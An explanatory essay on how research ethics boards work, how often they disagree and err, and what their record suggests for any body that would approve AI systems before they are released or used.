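# What the record of research ethics boards suggests about approving AI systems before use

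## How ethics boards work and why they are compared with AI approval

An ethics board is a committee that must approve research on people before it starts. It is called an institutional review board (IRB) in American law and a research ethics committee (REC) in Britain. A doctor who wants to try an experimental drug on patients, or a psychologist who wants to put volunteers under stress, sends the board a plan of the study (the protocol) and waits for approval. Prior approval is the general term for a rule that an activity may not begin until a reviewing body approves it.

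Some people now want to require an outside body's approval before a company releases a powerful artificial intelligence (AI) system, or before a system takes some drastic step. Ethics boards have held this kind of power for about half a century, and there is an unusual amount of evidence on how it works in practice. Researchers have sent one protocol to many boards, sat in on meetings and timed decisions.

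That evidence applies only partly to AI. Ethics boards are numerous and mostly local, whereas a national AI regulator would be a single office. Two boards may reach different decisions on the same protocol partly because they are separate bodies. A single regulator would avoid that kind of disagreement, though its staff might still treat similar cases differently from one year to the next. A bad decision by a local board usually affects one study, but a bad decision by a national AI regulator could affect everyone who uses the system or lives alongside it.

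### From Tuskegee to the Common Rule

The fullest recent account of the American system is *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. It traces the boards back to the scandal over a syphilis study that the US Public Health Service began with the Tuskegee Institute in 1932. The researchers enrolled hundreds of African American men, some with syphilis and some without, to record the natural course of the disease. Penicillin was the standard treatment by 1943, but nobody offered it to the infected men until the Associated Press reported on their mistreatment in 1972.

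Congress passed the National Research Act two years later. Under the Act, any organisation applying for federal health department funding for biomedical or behavioural research on people had to set up a board to review that research. The Act also created a national commission, whose 1979 Belmont Report is still the ethical basis of the American rules. The report's principles are respect for persons (letting people decide for themselves, and protecting those less able to), beneficence (keeping harm low and benefit high) and justice (which, among other things, forbids researchers to choose subjects because they are easily available).

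In 1981, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised their separate rules to match as closely as their statutes allowed, according to HHS. Ten years later, 15 federal departments and agencies adopted identical regulations, which became known as the Common Rule. The agencies published a substantial revision in January 2017 that took effect in July 2018. It widened the range of studies exempt from review, ended yearly re-review for many low-risk studies, and required consent forms to put the key information near the beginning. It also required most federally supported studies that span several institutions to use a single board instead of one at each site.

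The Common Rule applies to federally funded research, and the FDA's rules apply to research on the products it regulates, whoever funds it. A privately funded trial of a new surgical technique can therefore fall outside both, although a board may review it anyway. AI developers spend mostly private money, so a rule for them would need a basis other than federal funding, which Congress used in 1974.

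### One protocol, from submission to yearly review

Suppose a researcher at a university hospital wants to give an experimental drug to a group of patients. The researcher submits the protocol, the consent form and related documents to the ethics board, whose office sorts the submission by risk. The University of Minnesota's *IRB Performance & Metrics* page describes a division of labour typical of the law's design, in which experienced staff handle exempt studies, at least one board member handles expedited ones, and the full board meets to consider anything above minimal risk.

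The exempt categories cover research the agencies consider nearly harmless. They include anonymous surveys, comparisons of ordinary teaching methods, taste tests of wholesome food, and experiments in which consenting adults play an online game or solve puzzles under various noise conditions. Under federal guidance, someone other than the investigator should decide whether a study is exempt.

Expedited review is for studies that appear on an official list and involve no more than minimal risk. Legally, risk is minimal if the expected harm or discomfort is neither more likely nor greater than what people ordinarily meet in daily life or in routine physical or psychological examinations. One experienced board member can approve such a study alone, but only the full board can reject a study, according to the current text of the Common Rule in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations.

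Full-board review accounts for a minority of ethics boards' work. AAHRPP (2022), an association that accredits research protection programmes, collected figures from the academic organisations it accredits. In 2021 the median organisation had 662 active studies that had gone through expedited review and 225 that had been reviewed by a convened board. It had also made 290 exemption decisions within a year.

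The drug trial has to go to the full board. A majority of members must attend, including at least one whose main concerns lie outside science, and approval takes a majority of those present. Before voting yes the board must find that the study meets every one of the criteria in section 46.111 of title 45 of the federal regulations. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021) gives them in full, and in plain words they come to this:

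- The study keeps risks to participants as low as sound design allows and, where it can, relies on procedures the patients are already undergoing for their own care.
- The remaining risks are reasonable in relation to any benefit to participants and to the importance of the knowledge the study may produce.
- The selection of participants is fair, with particular attention to people who are open to pressure, such as children and prisoners.
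- The researcher will obtain and document informed consent, except where the rules permit a waiver.
- Where appropriate, the researcher will monitor the incoming data for signs of danger and keep personal information confidential.
- Extra safeguards are in place if some participants are vulnerable to coercion or undue influence.

This list contains no numbers and doesn't specify how much risk is reasonable for a given amount of knowledge, so each board has to decide for itself, and two careful boards can judge the same protocol differently.

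The criteria are also deliberately narrow. Under the regulation, a board should not count among the risks the "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy. Many of the harms that people fear from AI are of this kind, because they would come later and affect people who never took part in any test. An AI body would have to weigh these effects, which American ethics boards must leave aside, so the boards' history offers little evidence on how well anyone does that.

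The board may approve the trial, require changes as a condition of approval, or disapprove it. If it disapproves the trial, it must give the researcher written reasons and a chance to respond. If it requires changes, it might ask, for example, for a plainer consent form and an additional blood test. Once the researcher has made the changes and the board has accepted them, enrolment can begin if the hospital also agrees. Hospital officials may block a study that the board has approved, but they may not approve one that it has not.

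The board's authority continues after approval. The researcher must report unexpected problems, and must get permission before changing the protocol unless the change removes an immediate hazard to a participant. The board must review the drug trial again at least once a year while patients are still receiving the drug. It can send someone to observe the research, and can suspend or end its approval if the researcher breaks the conditions or participants suffer unexpected serious harm. At the outset, though, the board reviews the protocol, which is the researcher's own written description of what they intend to do.

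### Who sits on a board, who pays and who oversees it

An American board needs at least five members of varied backgrounds. They must include someone whose main concerns are scientific, someone whose main concerns are nonscientific, and someone who has no tie to the institution, personally or through immediate family. A member with a conflicting interest in a study may supply information about it but may not take part in the review. The board can invite outside experts, but they cannot vote. These minimums are low enough that, on a board of five, three people can hold a meeting and two of them can approve a study, even if the member from outside the institution is absent.

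Universities and hospitals mostly staff and pay for their own boards. Some experts GAO interviewed described the members of such boards as largely unpaid volunteers, with other work competing for their time. In the AAHRPP figures, though, 88 per cent of academic organisations paid their chairs and vice-chairs, and 33 per cent paid the ordinary members who came from their own staff. The median organisation spent $670,000 a year on its boards and employed between nine and ten people to run them. Organisations that seek accreditation are probably better resourced than most, so these figures may overstate pay, spending and staffing across the system as a whole. A small group of independent boards, which do not belong to research institutions, charge a fee for each review and handle a growing share of drug trials.

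Two federal bodies oversee the boards. The Office for Human Research Protections, part of the health department, covers research that the department conducts or supports, and the FDA covers studies of the drugs, devices and other products it regulates. Their inspectors check whether boards have followed the regulations.

In April 2021 the United States had 2,303 active boards, run by 1,780 organisations, and 56 per cent of the boards were at universities. GAO counted only boards that had reported reviewing at least one federally covered protocol in the year before they registered or renewed; another 1,130 registered boards reported none. With fewer than 1.3 boards per organisation on average, an institution usually reviews its own staff's research.

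Britain has gone further towards a national service. The Health Research Authority (HRA) was created in 2011 as an arm's-length body of the health department (HRA, *HRA Strategy 2025-28*). It appoints the 64 committees in England, which have about 900 volunteer members (HRA, *Managing REC members recruitment and appointment policy*). With Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, it runs a service of more than 80 committees. Each has up to 15 members, and a third are lay members, who are neither researchers by profession nor registered health professionals (HRA, *Research Ethics Committees overview*).

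The Health Research Authority and the devolved administrations jointly issued the rules for these committees in the *UK Research Ethics Committee (REC) Policy Document* (2026), which took effect on 28 April 2026. No more than one committee reviews a proposal, unless the law requires another or the applicant appeals. Members receive expenses but no pay, and a committee may not charge applicants. It has 30 days to give a first outcome, which may be a favourable opinion, a favourable opinion subject to conditions, or an unfavourable one. The committees gave 3,990 final opinions in 2025, and the Authority's *Research Ethics Committee review* page reports median times of 28 days for non-commercial studies and 29 for commercial ones. The Authority's *Performance report 2024-25* says that members in England volunteered more than 75,000 hours in 2024, which is over 80 hours each if there were 900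 of them.

British committees accept what applicants tell them without investigating whether it is true. They leave the quality of the science to the study's sponsor and its expert reviewers, and the safety of medicines chiefly to the medicines regulator. This division of labour works because those other bodies exist. An AI approval body that relied on developers' accounts in the same way would need someone else to check them.

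### What people want to approve in AI, and how to judge it

Proposals to require prior approval for AI cover three kinds of activity. The first is training or releasing a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. The second is an organisation's use of a system. A hospital, for example, would need permission before letting an AI tool rank patients by urgency. The third is a single high-stakes action. An AI agent, or the person operating it, would have to ask before moving a large sum of money or changing the controls of a power grid.

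Ethics review is most like approving an organisation's use of an AI system, because a board typically reviews what its own institution plans to do. Approving frontier models would involve far fewer decisions, each with much wider effects. Approving an AI system's individual actions would involve a great many decisions, some needed within seconds. Boards have little experience of that, since they approve a plan and then leave the researcher to carry it out.

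Any approval body can make two kinds of mistake: a wrongful approval, which lets through something that turns out to do unacceptable harm, and a wrongful refusal, which stops or spoils something that would have been acceptable. Five tests help to show how often a system makes these mistakes and what other burdens it imposes: consistency, procedural drift, capture, the harm caused by delay, and actual protection.

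Review is consistent when different reviewers, or the same reviewer at different times, give the same proposal the same answer. If one board approves a study and another refuses it on the same facts, at least one has probably made a mistake, even if nobody can tell which.

Procedural drift is the gradual shift of a reviewer's effort from judging risk to completing and documenting procedure. American boards must keep minutes that show attendance, the count of each vote, the basis for every required change and a summary of disputed points. An inspector can check these records quickly, but it is much harder to check whether the board judged a drug's risk sensibly. A board that wants to pass inspection therefore has reason to focus on its records.

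Capture happens when a reviewer comes to serve the interests of those it reviews, through money, dependence or a shared outlook. Both main American arrangements clearly create an opportunity for capture, because members of a university board review their colleagues and an independent board depends on fees from its clients.

Delay takes up researchers' and reviewers' time, and it can also harm other people. If an experimental drug works, patients who fall ill while a decision is pending go without it.

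The test of actual protection is whether people are safer because of the review. It matters more than the other four tests and is the hardest to apply. GAO notes that validated measures are lacking and that many others, from sponsors to investigators, share responsibility for participants' safety. Harms that a board prevented also can't be counted. A board could do well on the other tests, making prompt, consistent and impartial decisions without needless paperwork, and still protect few people if no protocol described the serious dangers.

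## What theory predicts about a body that can say no

Nobody can be certain in advance whether a proposal will do harm. A reviewer must approve or refuse it based on the applicant's account of the plan and perhaps some early test results. Over enough proposals, any reviewer will wrongly approve some and wrongly refuse others, and a stricter reviewer will usually make fewer wrongful approvals but more wrongful refusals. In *The Pathologies of Institutional Review Boards* (2007), the law professor David Hyman argues that a good system keeps down the combined total of the losses from both kinds of error and the cost of running the reviews.

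### A worked example

Suppose a body receives 1,000 proposals, 20 of which would do unacceptable harm. It stops 60 per cent of the harmful ones and 10 per cent of the harmless ones. These figures are made up to illustrate the arithmetic.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 12 | 98 | 110 |
| Allowed | 8 | 882 | 890 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The reviewer is right in only 12 of its 110 refusals, or about 11 per cent. It is six times as likely to stop a harmful proposal as a harmless one, but most of its refusals are wrong because harmless proposals outnumber harmful ones by 49 to 1.

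Of the proposals the body approves, 0.9 per cent are harmful, compared with 2 per cent of those it receives. Review therefore cuts the risk by more than half but does not remove it. The bioethicist Holly Fernandez Lynch made a similar point about ethics boards to the magazine Undark (2024), saying that approval means a group of reasonable people found the study acceptable to offer, and does not guarantee that nothing bad will happen.

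To decide whether this review is worth having, compare it with no review at all, when all 1,000 proposals would go ahead. Let H be the harm averted for each harmful proposal stopped, F the loss from each wrongful refusal, and D the cost of review and delay for each proposal, all in the same unit. Review is worthwhile if

12H > 98F + 1,000D

The inequality leaves out the eight harmful proposals that the reviewer misses, because they would do the same damage without review. Dividing by the 12 harmful proposals stopped gives roughly H > 8.2F + 83D, so the harm prevented by stopping each one must outweigh about eight wrongful refusals and 83 reviews. If D is 1 and F is 20, H must be above about 247.

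More generally, if a share p of proposals is harmful, and the reviewer stops a share s of the harmful ones and a share f of the harmless ones, the condition is spH > f(1 − p)F + D. The result depends heavily on p. If only 2 proposals in 1,000 are harmful, the same reviewer stops an average of 1.2 harmful ones and almost 100 harmless ones. Only about 1 per cent of its refusals are right, and H must now exceed about 2,500. Ethics boards handle many studies in which serious harm is very unlikely, so this result counts against giving every study the same scrutiny. Sorting studies by risk first, as American boards do, should mean that a larger share of the studies sent to the full board are dangerous.

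When H is very large, review passes the test easily. At 10,000 units, the original reviewer averts 120,000 units of harm and loses 2,960 units of value, and it would still break even if it caught only 3 in every 200 harmful proposals. But the test only compares review with doing nothing. The eight harmful proposals that get through would do 80,000 units of harm. A complete ban would prevent that harm but block 882 more harmless proposals, worth 17,640 units. On these figures, a ban is better than this reviewer once H passes 2,080. Fear of a catastrophe therefore supports prior approval only if the reviewer misses very little, and otherwise supports a ban.

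### Who gets the blame

The break-even condition includes losses to everyone, but the reviewer personally bears only some of them. Officials and critics of drug regulation noticed long ago that these are mostly the losses from wrongful approval. In *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (1977), the political scientist David Seidman quotes FDA commissioner Alexander Schmidt's complaint that Congress had held so many hearings to criticise drug approvals in the previous ten years that the agency had not tried to count them. Schmidt said he could not find a single hearing in the agency's whole history that had investigated a failure to approve a drug.

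Henry Miller, a former FDA official, has described how this affects decisions. In the early 1980s, Miller's team was ready to recommend approval of genetically engineered human insulin after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. Miller's supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling but refused to sign, saying, "think how bad it will look that we approved the drug so quickly".

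*Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction of New Drugs*, a critique that repeats Miller's story, attributes the bias to which victims the public can see. Reporters can interview the parents of a child killed by a drug's side effects, but parents whose child dies for lack of a drug still under review may never learn that it existed. People on the regulators' side have made the same observation. In *The risks of risk aversion in drug regulation*, Eichler, Bloechl Daum and colleagues (2013) called the harm from unsafe drugs obvious and the harm from absent ones less apparent.

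Critics of ethics boards have borrowed the argument. In *The Censor's Hand*, the law professor Carl Schneider (2015) contends that the boards inevitably do more harm than good. He told Inside Higher Ed that a board risks little by saying no, because researchers dare not alienate it, whereas saying yes exposes it to lawsuits, federal sanctions and embarrassment for its institution. In *From Oversight to Overkill*, the physician Simon Whitney also blames the system for blocking medical advances. City Journal's review of Whitney's book points to the federal overseer's power to threaten an entire institution by withdrawing its board's licence to operate.

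Hyman adds that a researcher who fights a decision will need the same board's approval for the next project, and that patients who would have benefited from a blocked study may not know about it. Nobody counts wrongful refusals, so there is no pressure to reduce them when they increase. Hyman calls the result a "one-way ratchet". Hyman also says researchers have nobody to appeal to, though this is less true in Britain, where applicants can ask for a second committee.

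The argument continues. In *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It*, Pearce (2026) complains that board members judge acceptable risk for dying patients while safe themselves. Answering critics two months later, Pearce imagined a terrorist infecting the members of a board with a fatal disease, and predicted that they would then meet more often and accept more risk. The thought experiment illustrates the claim that F looks small to people who don't bear it, but it provides no evidence of how large F is.

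The victims of a wrongful approval can also be hard to see. *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (Carpenter and Ting, 2007) gives the example of Vioxx, an arthritis drug that its maker withdrew in 2004 after a trial showed a doubling of heart attacks and strokes. An FDA epidemiologist suggested that it had caused between 27,000 and 55,000 deaths. Heart attacks are common, so few families could have known that the drug was responsible. By contrast, well-organised AIDS patients made the FDA answer for drugs it was withholding. Fear of blame should therefore make reviewers most cautious about harms that are sudden and easy to trace. An AI regulator might greatly fear being blamed for a system that shut down a power grid, but hardly fear it for one that made thousands of slightly worse medical decisions.

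### When caution is justified

Fear of blame may make a reviewer cautious without making them too cautious. If wrongful approvals do far more damage than wrongful refusals, a reviewer should lean towards refusal, as the fear encourages them to do. Let H be the loss from approving a harmful proposal and F the loss from refusing a harmless one. For a single proposal, leaving aside the time and money spent on review, refusing is better when the probability of harm is greater than F/(F + H). If the two losses are equal, the threshold is 50 per cent. If H is 49 times F, it falls to 2 per cent, and a reviewer should refuse some proposals that are almost certainly harmless.

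Seidman opens with an FDA lawyer's remark that thalidomide would be on the market if it cured leukaemia. But it was a sedative, and that benefit did not justify the severe birth defects it caused. Carpenter and Ting include this kind of caution in their mathematical model of approval. If the regulator approves a product, the company gains the product's value, x, while the regulator gains only x − k. The term k can represent the extra margin that a public afraid of a "product safety disaster" would demand.

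The same reasoning sometimes supports a looser standard for approval. The free-market think tank FEE quotes a statistical study of the FDA's usual standard for trials, which allows a 2.5 per cent chance of passing an ineffective drug. The study found that the best figure for pancreatic cancer was 27.9 per cent, because patients with so little time lose less by trying a useless drug than by missing a good one. It also found the usual standard slightly too lenient in some other cases.

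The case for caution is stronger when harm is irreversible. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction of New Drugs* claims that wrongful approvals correct themselves, since bad outcomes lead to complaints, lawsuits and medical review, whereas nothing brings a wrongful refusal to light. This is reasonable for a drug that a company can withdraw, but it fails if nobody can undo the first bad outcome. Schneider would replace ethics boards by regulating researchers as we regulate doctors and journalists, punishing wrongdoers afterwards. That also works only for harms that society can absorb while it learns. *Certified Safe* (2024), a report that advocates approval regulation for frontier AI, appeals partly to national security and to future risks, where waiting to see what goes wrong could be very harmful.

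Nobody can measure H for a disaster that hasn't happened. In the 1970s the economist Sam Peltzman compared the cost of occasional thalidomide-like tragedies with the cost of delaying major new treatments, and suggested that Americans would probably be better off accepting more such tragedies. The FDA replied that it had no way of pricing a human life or a severe birth defect, then asserted that the benefits of regulation far outweighed the costs without measuring either. Seidman, who tells the story, regards Peltzman's analysis as highly speculative too.

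Defenders of review can also point out that removing a biased reviewer would leave the decision to applicants, who have biases of their own. Hyman concedes that researchers' incentives tend to be the opposite of a board's, so they care more about wrongful refusals than wrongful approvals. Seidman argues that drug companies have reason to mislead because doctors cannot easily check what they are told. In the loosely regulated markets of Latin America, manufacturers made bigger claims for their drugs and disclosed fewer hazards than they did in the United States.

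David Hunter (2015), in *Is research ethics regulation really killing people?*, disputes what critics count as F and D. If a trial recruits slowly because patients must give informed consent, Hunter would not blame the board for that delay, since researchers ought to seek consent anyway. He adds that a delay to one project doesn't waste all of the time, because researchers usually work on something else while they wait. This second point seems weaker for a patient who needs the delayed treatment. The condition may also leave out a benefit. Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff (2009), in *Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence*, ask whether approval makes consumers more confident in products before they have tried them. If it does, and the confidence is deserved, that benefit belongs on the left-hand side with H.

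### What to look for in the evidence

Both sides expect boards to be cautious, so caution alone doesn't show which is right. If fear of blame drives boards, we should expect them to demand changes even to studies with trivial risks, and to tighten up after a scandal without relaxing later. If they weigh harms sensibly, we should expect them to be strict about studies that could do severe or lasting damage and to approve the others quickly.

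Fear of blame should also produce paperwork, because records are what inspectors can most easily check. After a healthy volunteer died in a study at Johns Hopkins University, two federal agencies criticised the board for poor minutes and for leaving most protocols to subcommittees. Hyman objects that no one considered whether better minutes would have prevented the death. A board that fears blame would also want to involve more people in each decision. One FDA official told an audience that the agency sought outside advice as a way of "broadening responsibility". A board that cared mainly about protecting participants would spend most of its time on what the researchers plan to do to them, and the changes it required would usually make studies safer.

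Fear of blame alone would make every board strict in much the same way, so it doesn't explain why boards vary. Schneider's explanation is that boards have vague principles instead of clear rules, their members can't be expert in everything they review, and they need not explain themselves. The last complaint goes too far, because American boards must give written reasons for a refusal. The complaint about vague principles is fair, and it implies that boards will give different answers to the same protocol. Careful boards would differ too, but mainly over close cases, and they should agree about glaring dangers. A disagreement still doesn't show who is right. Hunter mentions a study whose researchers thought the New Zealand committee overzealous, and points out that this committee might have been the only one to spot the risks.

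A captured reviewer would behave differently again, going easy on the applicants it depends on.

### Deterrence and detection

The worked example began with a fixed pile of 1,000 proposals, but applicants decide what to submit knowing that someone will review it. Review can therefore prevent a bad proposal from going ahead through detection, when the board stops it after it arrives, or through deterrence, when its author never submits it because they expect a refusal or don't want to face the questions.

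In Carpenter and Ting's model, a company knows more than the regulator about how good its product is likely to be. At each stage, the company can run another trial, submit the product or give up, and both trials and submissions cost money. The regulator sees the trial results but not the company's private estimate.

For example, the model could have a strong product that starts with an expected quality of 4 out of 10 and a weak one that starts with 3 out of 10, as though the company had already seen that many successes in ten trials. The regulator wants an expected quality above 0.41. The strong product needs one more success, which raises it to 5 out of 11, or 0.45. The weak product needs two, because the first raises it only to 4 out of 11, or 0.36, and the second to 5 out of 12, just under 0.42. But after one success the regulator can't tell the two apart, so the company with the weak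 product may submit it then and hope to pass.

Carpenter and Ting conclude that the regulator can deter the worst products but can't screen out those just below its standard. They tested their model on 25 years of FDA decisions and found that, under particular conditions, larger companies were less likely to win approval for drugs that turned out badly. This fits the idea that errors depend partly on which companies submit which products, though the data are observational.

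Something similar could happen with ethics boards. A psychologist who knows that a board will ask about consent might abandon a cruel experiment, or redesign it before anyone else sees it. Review can also deter good proposals. In *How ethics committees and requirements are structuring health research in the Philippines*, one researcher speculated that review fees, typically between $416 and $1,040, discourage people without institutional funding. The Mercatus Center, a research institute at George Mason University, reports that doubling the length of FDA review is associated with about six fewer drugs in development for the disease concerned.

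If review deters a harmful proposals and b harmless ones, the break-even condition becomes

(12 + a)H > (98 + b)F + 1,000D

With the earlier costs of 20 for a wrongful refusal and 1 for a review, if review deters 200 harmless proposals and 30 harmful ones, H need only exceed about 166. If it deters the same 200 harmless proposals but no harmful ones, H must exceed 580. The verdict can therefore depend on how many harmless and harmful proposals review deters, and no board's files contain either number.

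Deterred proposals are hard to find by other means too. A researcher who drops an idea seldom leaves a record of it, and may have dropped it for another reason, such as fear of a lawsuit or colleagues' disapproval. When the newsletter IRB Advisor asked the psychiatrist Robert Klitzman, who has written a book about the boards, whether they had deterred unethical research, he replied that complete data were lacking. A board that refuses almost nothing might be deterring the worst proposals, or might be approving whatever it receives. To find out which, someone would need a comparable set of studies by researchers who never expected a review. Such studies are scarce because many universities review research on people regardless of who funds it.

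## Do boards agree? The same proposal sent to several of them

Consistency is the easiest of the five tests to study, because it takes only one protocol and several boards, and nobody has to know whether the research would have been safe. When boards read the same documents and give different answers, the difference must come from the boards or their local circumstances.

Much of the evidence came about by accident. For decades, an American trial that recruited patients at 40 hospitals usually needed permission from 40 boards, so the research team saw how each board treated the same protocol, and some teams published what they saw. Other researchers have tested boards deliberately by sending them flawed or contentious applications.

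### Studies that met many boards

Sixteen American boards reviewed the same trial of ventilator settings for patients with acute lung injury. Silverman and colleagues (2001), in *Variability among institutional review boards' decisions*, collected the consent forms and asked which practices each board had approved. One board had waived informed consent, five let researchers obtain it by telephone, and three allowed prisoners to enrol. Whether a patient could enter the trial without anyone's consent therefore depended on the hospital.

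Federal regulations list the basic elements of informed consent, such as a description of the risks. Only three of the 16 forms contained all of them. Ten lacked one or two, and three lacked three or four. The easiest form to read suited a reader of about 13, and the hardest suited a first-year university student. Boards can reasonably disagree about telephone consent, but they all worked under the same list of elements, and most had apparently approved forms that didn't meet it.

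*Variation in institutional review board responses to a standard protocol* (Stair and colleagues, 2001) describes another trial, in which 44 boards reviewed the same protocol. The boards differed over details, asking for an average of 3.5 changes each, but all of them eventually approved the basic protocol.

Boards also disagree about how closely to review a study, since each must decide for itself whether the risk is more than minimal as the law defines it. *Problematic variation in local institutional review of a multicenter genetic epidemiology study*, by McWilliams, Hoover-Fong and colleagues, reports a survey of 42 cystic fibrosis centres taking part in one genetic study, of which 31 replied. Their boards rated the study's risk anywhere from minimal to high. Seven gave it expedited review and 24 gave it full-board review. Ten did not require the children's own agreement, and the number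 of consent forms a board required ranged from one to four. McWilliams and colleagues concluded that participants were getting uneven protection and called for reforms such as central review.

*IRB differences hamper multicenter trials* reports a similar result from a survey of 68 hospitals that handled an identical protocol. Most of the boards used expedited review, some declared the study exempt and 17 per cent required a full-board review. Approval took between one day and 303 days. Expedited reviews took longer than full reviews, with a median of 30 days compared with 25. Any AI regime that keeps its closest scrutiny for high-risk systems will also need somebody to decide which systems those are, and the boards' record suggests that defining risk in words won't be enough to settle the question.

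Countries have disagreed about whether a study needs review at all. *Ethics review roulette* describes a trial of a leaflet meant to help older patients take part in consultations with their doctors. Austria, France, Germany and Switzerland did not require ethical review for it. Britain, Belgium and Slovenia sent the proposal to full committees, some of which wanted several copies of an application that took an estimated five days to prepare.

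Lee Green and colleagues published the most detailed of these accounts in 2006. They had designed their observational study, at 43 primary care clinics run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs, to qualify for expedited review. Ten sites expedited it, 31 required full review, one exempted it although it did not qualify for exemption, and one rejected it as too risky. All 43 clinics worked under the same national regulations, so it is hard to attribute the spread to differences in the law.

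Many of the sites' demands had little to do with risk. Twenty-three sites wanted the consent form to include sections that did not apply to the study. Five wanted doctors to sign a health-privacy authorisation, although the researchers were not asking for the doctors' health information. About three quarters of the sites sent the application back at least once, and some did so up to six times. Only 12 per cent required a change of substance or procedure, and most of the resubmissions dealt with the wording of the consent form.

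Twelve sites asked for provisions that would directly increase the risk to participants, and two insisted on them. The regulations cover one way a board can do this by being careful. If the main danger of a study is a breach of confidentiality, a signed consent form may be the only document that links a person to the study, so a board that insists on signatures creates a record that could leak.

Green's team spent about 4,680 staff hours on ethics review over 19 months, equivalent to more than two years of full-time work for one person. This came to roughly 109 hours per clinic. Approval took between 52 and 798 days, with a median of 286.

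All these accounts come from the applicants' side. Angell, Sutton and colleagues observed in *Consistency in research ethics committee decision-making* that investigators wrote much of the British evidence, usually after a frustrating experience. A team whose approvals went smoothly had less reason to publish, so the published cases probably exaggerate how badly boards disagree. Local conditions may also explain some of the variation, since one hospital may treat more prisoners or more patients who speak little English than another. But they can't explain all of it. According to *Ethics review roulette*, when 125 British committees reviewed one trial, two thirds withheld approval until the researchers made amendments unrelated to local circumstances.

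### Deliberate tests

Researchers can test boards with a protocol they choose instead of waiting for a suitable trial. In 1982 Goldman and Katz reported sending deliberately flawed medical protocols to boards at American universities. Because they had planted the flaws, they knew what a good reviewer ought to notice. They found substantial inconsistency in how the boards applied ethical, scientific and consent standards.

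In 2004 Seema Shah and colleagues studied risk ratings on their own, through a telephone survey of 188 chairs of American boards. They asked the chairs to put procedures that a study might carry out on children into legal categories of risk. A single blood draw, at 81 per cent, was the only procedure that a majority rated as minimal risk. For an allergy skin test, 23 per cent chose minimal risk, 43 per cent a minor increase over minimal risk, and 27 per cent more than a minor increase.

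The choice of category matters because an American board can't approve a procedure on its own authority if it offers a child no direct benefit and carries more than a minor increase over minimal risk. Roughly a quarter of the chairs put the skin test in a category that a board could easily approve, and another quarter put it in one that a board would normally have to stop. The chairs also disagreed about benefits. Sixty per cent counted extra psychological counselling as a direct benefit to the child, and 10 per cent counted payment as one. However, the chairs answered individually by telephone, and a board that discussed the same procedure might have reached a less extreme judgement.

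Between February 2004 and February 2005, Angell and colleagues had three British committees in one health region each review the same 18 applications. Angell, who was the committees' administrator, chose the applications to include different kinds of study and both new and experienced applicants. One committee took the lead on each application, and only its letter went to the applicant. The other two received the application among their ordinary business. It wasn't labelled as a test, though members may sometimes have guessed.

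All three committees gave the same decision on 11 of the 18 applications. The most common verdict by far was "provisional", meaning the committee wanted changes or more information before it decided. On five applications, at least one committee refused while at least one other left approval possible. On the other two, one committee decided the proposal was outside its remit while others reviewed it. One committee refused five applications and the others refused two each, so an applicant's chances depended partly on where the application went.

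### How much agreement is due to chance

Some of the agreement in 11 out of 18 cases could be due to chance, because the committees gave the same verdict so often. If two committees each answered "provisional" 80 per cent of the time and chose the applications at random, they would still agree on most of them. Kappa measures agreement after allowing for this. It is 0 when judges agree only as often as they would by chance, and 1 when they always agree.

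The published decisions are enough to work it out. The three committees made 54 decisions, and Angell and colleagues counted the only "favourable" one as provisional for this calculation.

| Decision | Number | Share of all decisions | Chance that two random decisions are both of this kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provisional | 43 | 79.6% | 63.4% |
| Unfavourable | 9 | 16.7% | 2.8% |
| Outside remit | 2 | 3.7% | 0.1% |
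| Total | 54 | 100% | 66.3% |

The last column is the square of each share. The squares add up to 66.3 per cent, which is how often two committees would agree by chance. Each application gives three pairs of committees to compare, or 54 pairs in all, and 41 of those pairs (75.9 per cent) actually agreed.

The committees therefore agreed 9.6 percentage points more often than expected by chance, while perfect agreement would have been 33.7 points above chance. Dividing 9.6 by 33.7 gives a kappa of about 0.29, close to the published figure of 0.286. Angell and colleagues describe this as "slight" agreement, probably better than chance.

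The sample is very small, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for kappa runs from −0.06 to 0.73, so the true figure could be no better than chance or could be fairly good. Kappa is also hard to interpret when one answer dominates, as "provisional" did here, because chance agreement is then so high that a few split decisions lower the score sharply. The study therefore doesn't establish that ethics boards in general have a kappa of 0.29, but it does show that the raw percentage makes them look more consistent than they are.

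### Same verdict, different reasons

Britain's Health Research Authority runs its own comparisons, called Shared Ethical Debate exercises. With the researchers' permission, it sends a real application that has already been reviewed to around 20 committees. Each committee discusses it at a meeting and sends back the minutes. Trace and Kolstoe (2017), in *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review*, analysed the minutes from two such exercises.

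One application was for a trial of Chinese herbal medicine against recurrent urinary infections, and the other was for a study of "safer sleep boxes" for newborns who share a bed with their parents. Trace and Kolstoe then did the same with the minutes from a third study, a trial called WHEAT. Its researchers had sent their application to 12 committees without revealing that they were also studying the committees. WHEAT compared two ways of giving blood transfusions to premature babies, and it enrolled babies unless their parents opted out.

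Trace and Kolstoe listed every theme each committee raised and called a theme a "top theme" if about half the committees or more had raised it. A committee's score is the share of its themes that were top themes, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

| Application | Committees | Verdicts | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbal medicine | 15 | 9 provisional, 6 unfavourable | 0.23 |
| Sleep box | 20 | 15 provisional, 5 unfavourable | 0.35 |
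| WHEAT | 12 | 9 favourable, 3 unfavourable | 0.32 |

On average, between two thirds and three quarters of the themes in a committee's minutes were ones that most other committees had not mentioned. Such themes made up less than half of the total for only one of the 47 committees. The committees that discussed the herbal medicine trial raised 130 different themes between them, but only eight came up in more than half the committees. Many of the rest were requests to clarify the information sheet or other paperwork. Trace and Kolstoe could not see from the minutes of any of the three exercises why similar discussions had led to different verdicts.

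The verdicts in the Authority's own exercises need careful interpretation. Committees normally question the researchers before deciding, but here they could not. They also knew it was an exercise, which may be why some raised a great many points and others hardly any. A few of the refusals over the sleep box or the herbs might have become approvals after a short conversation with the researchers.

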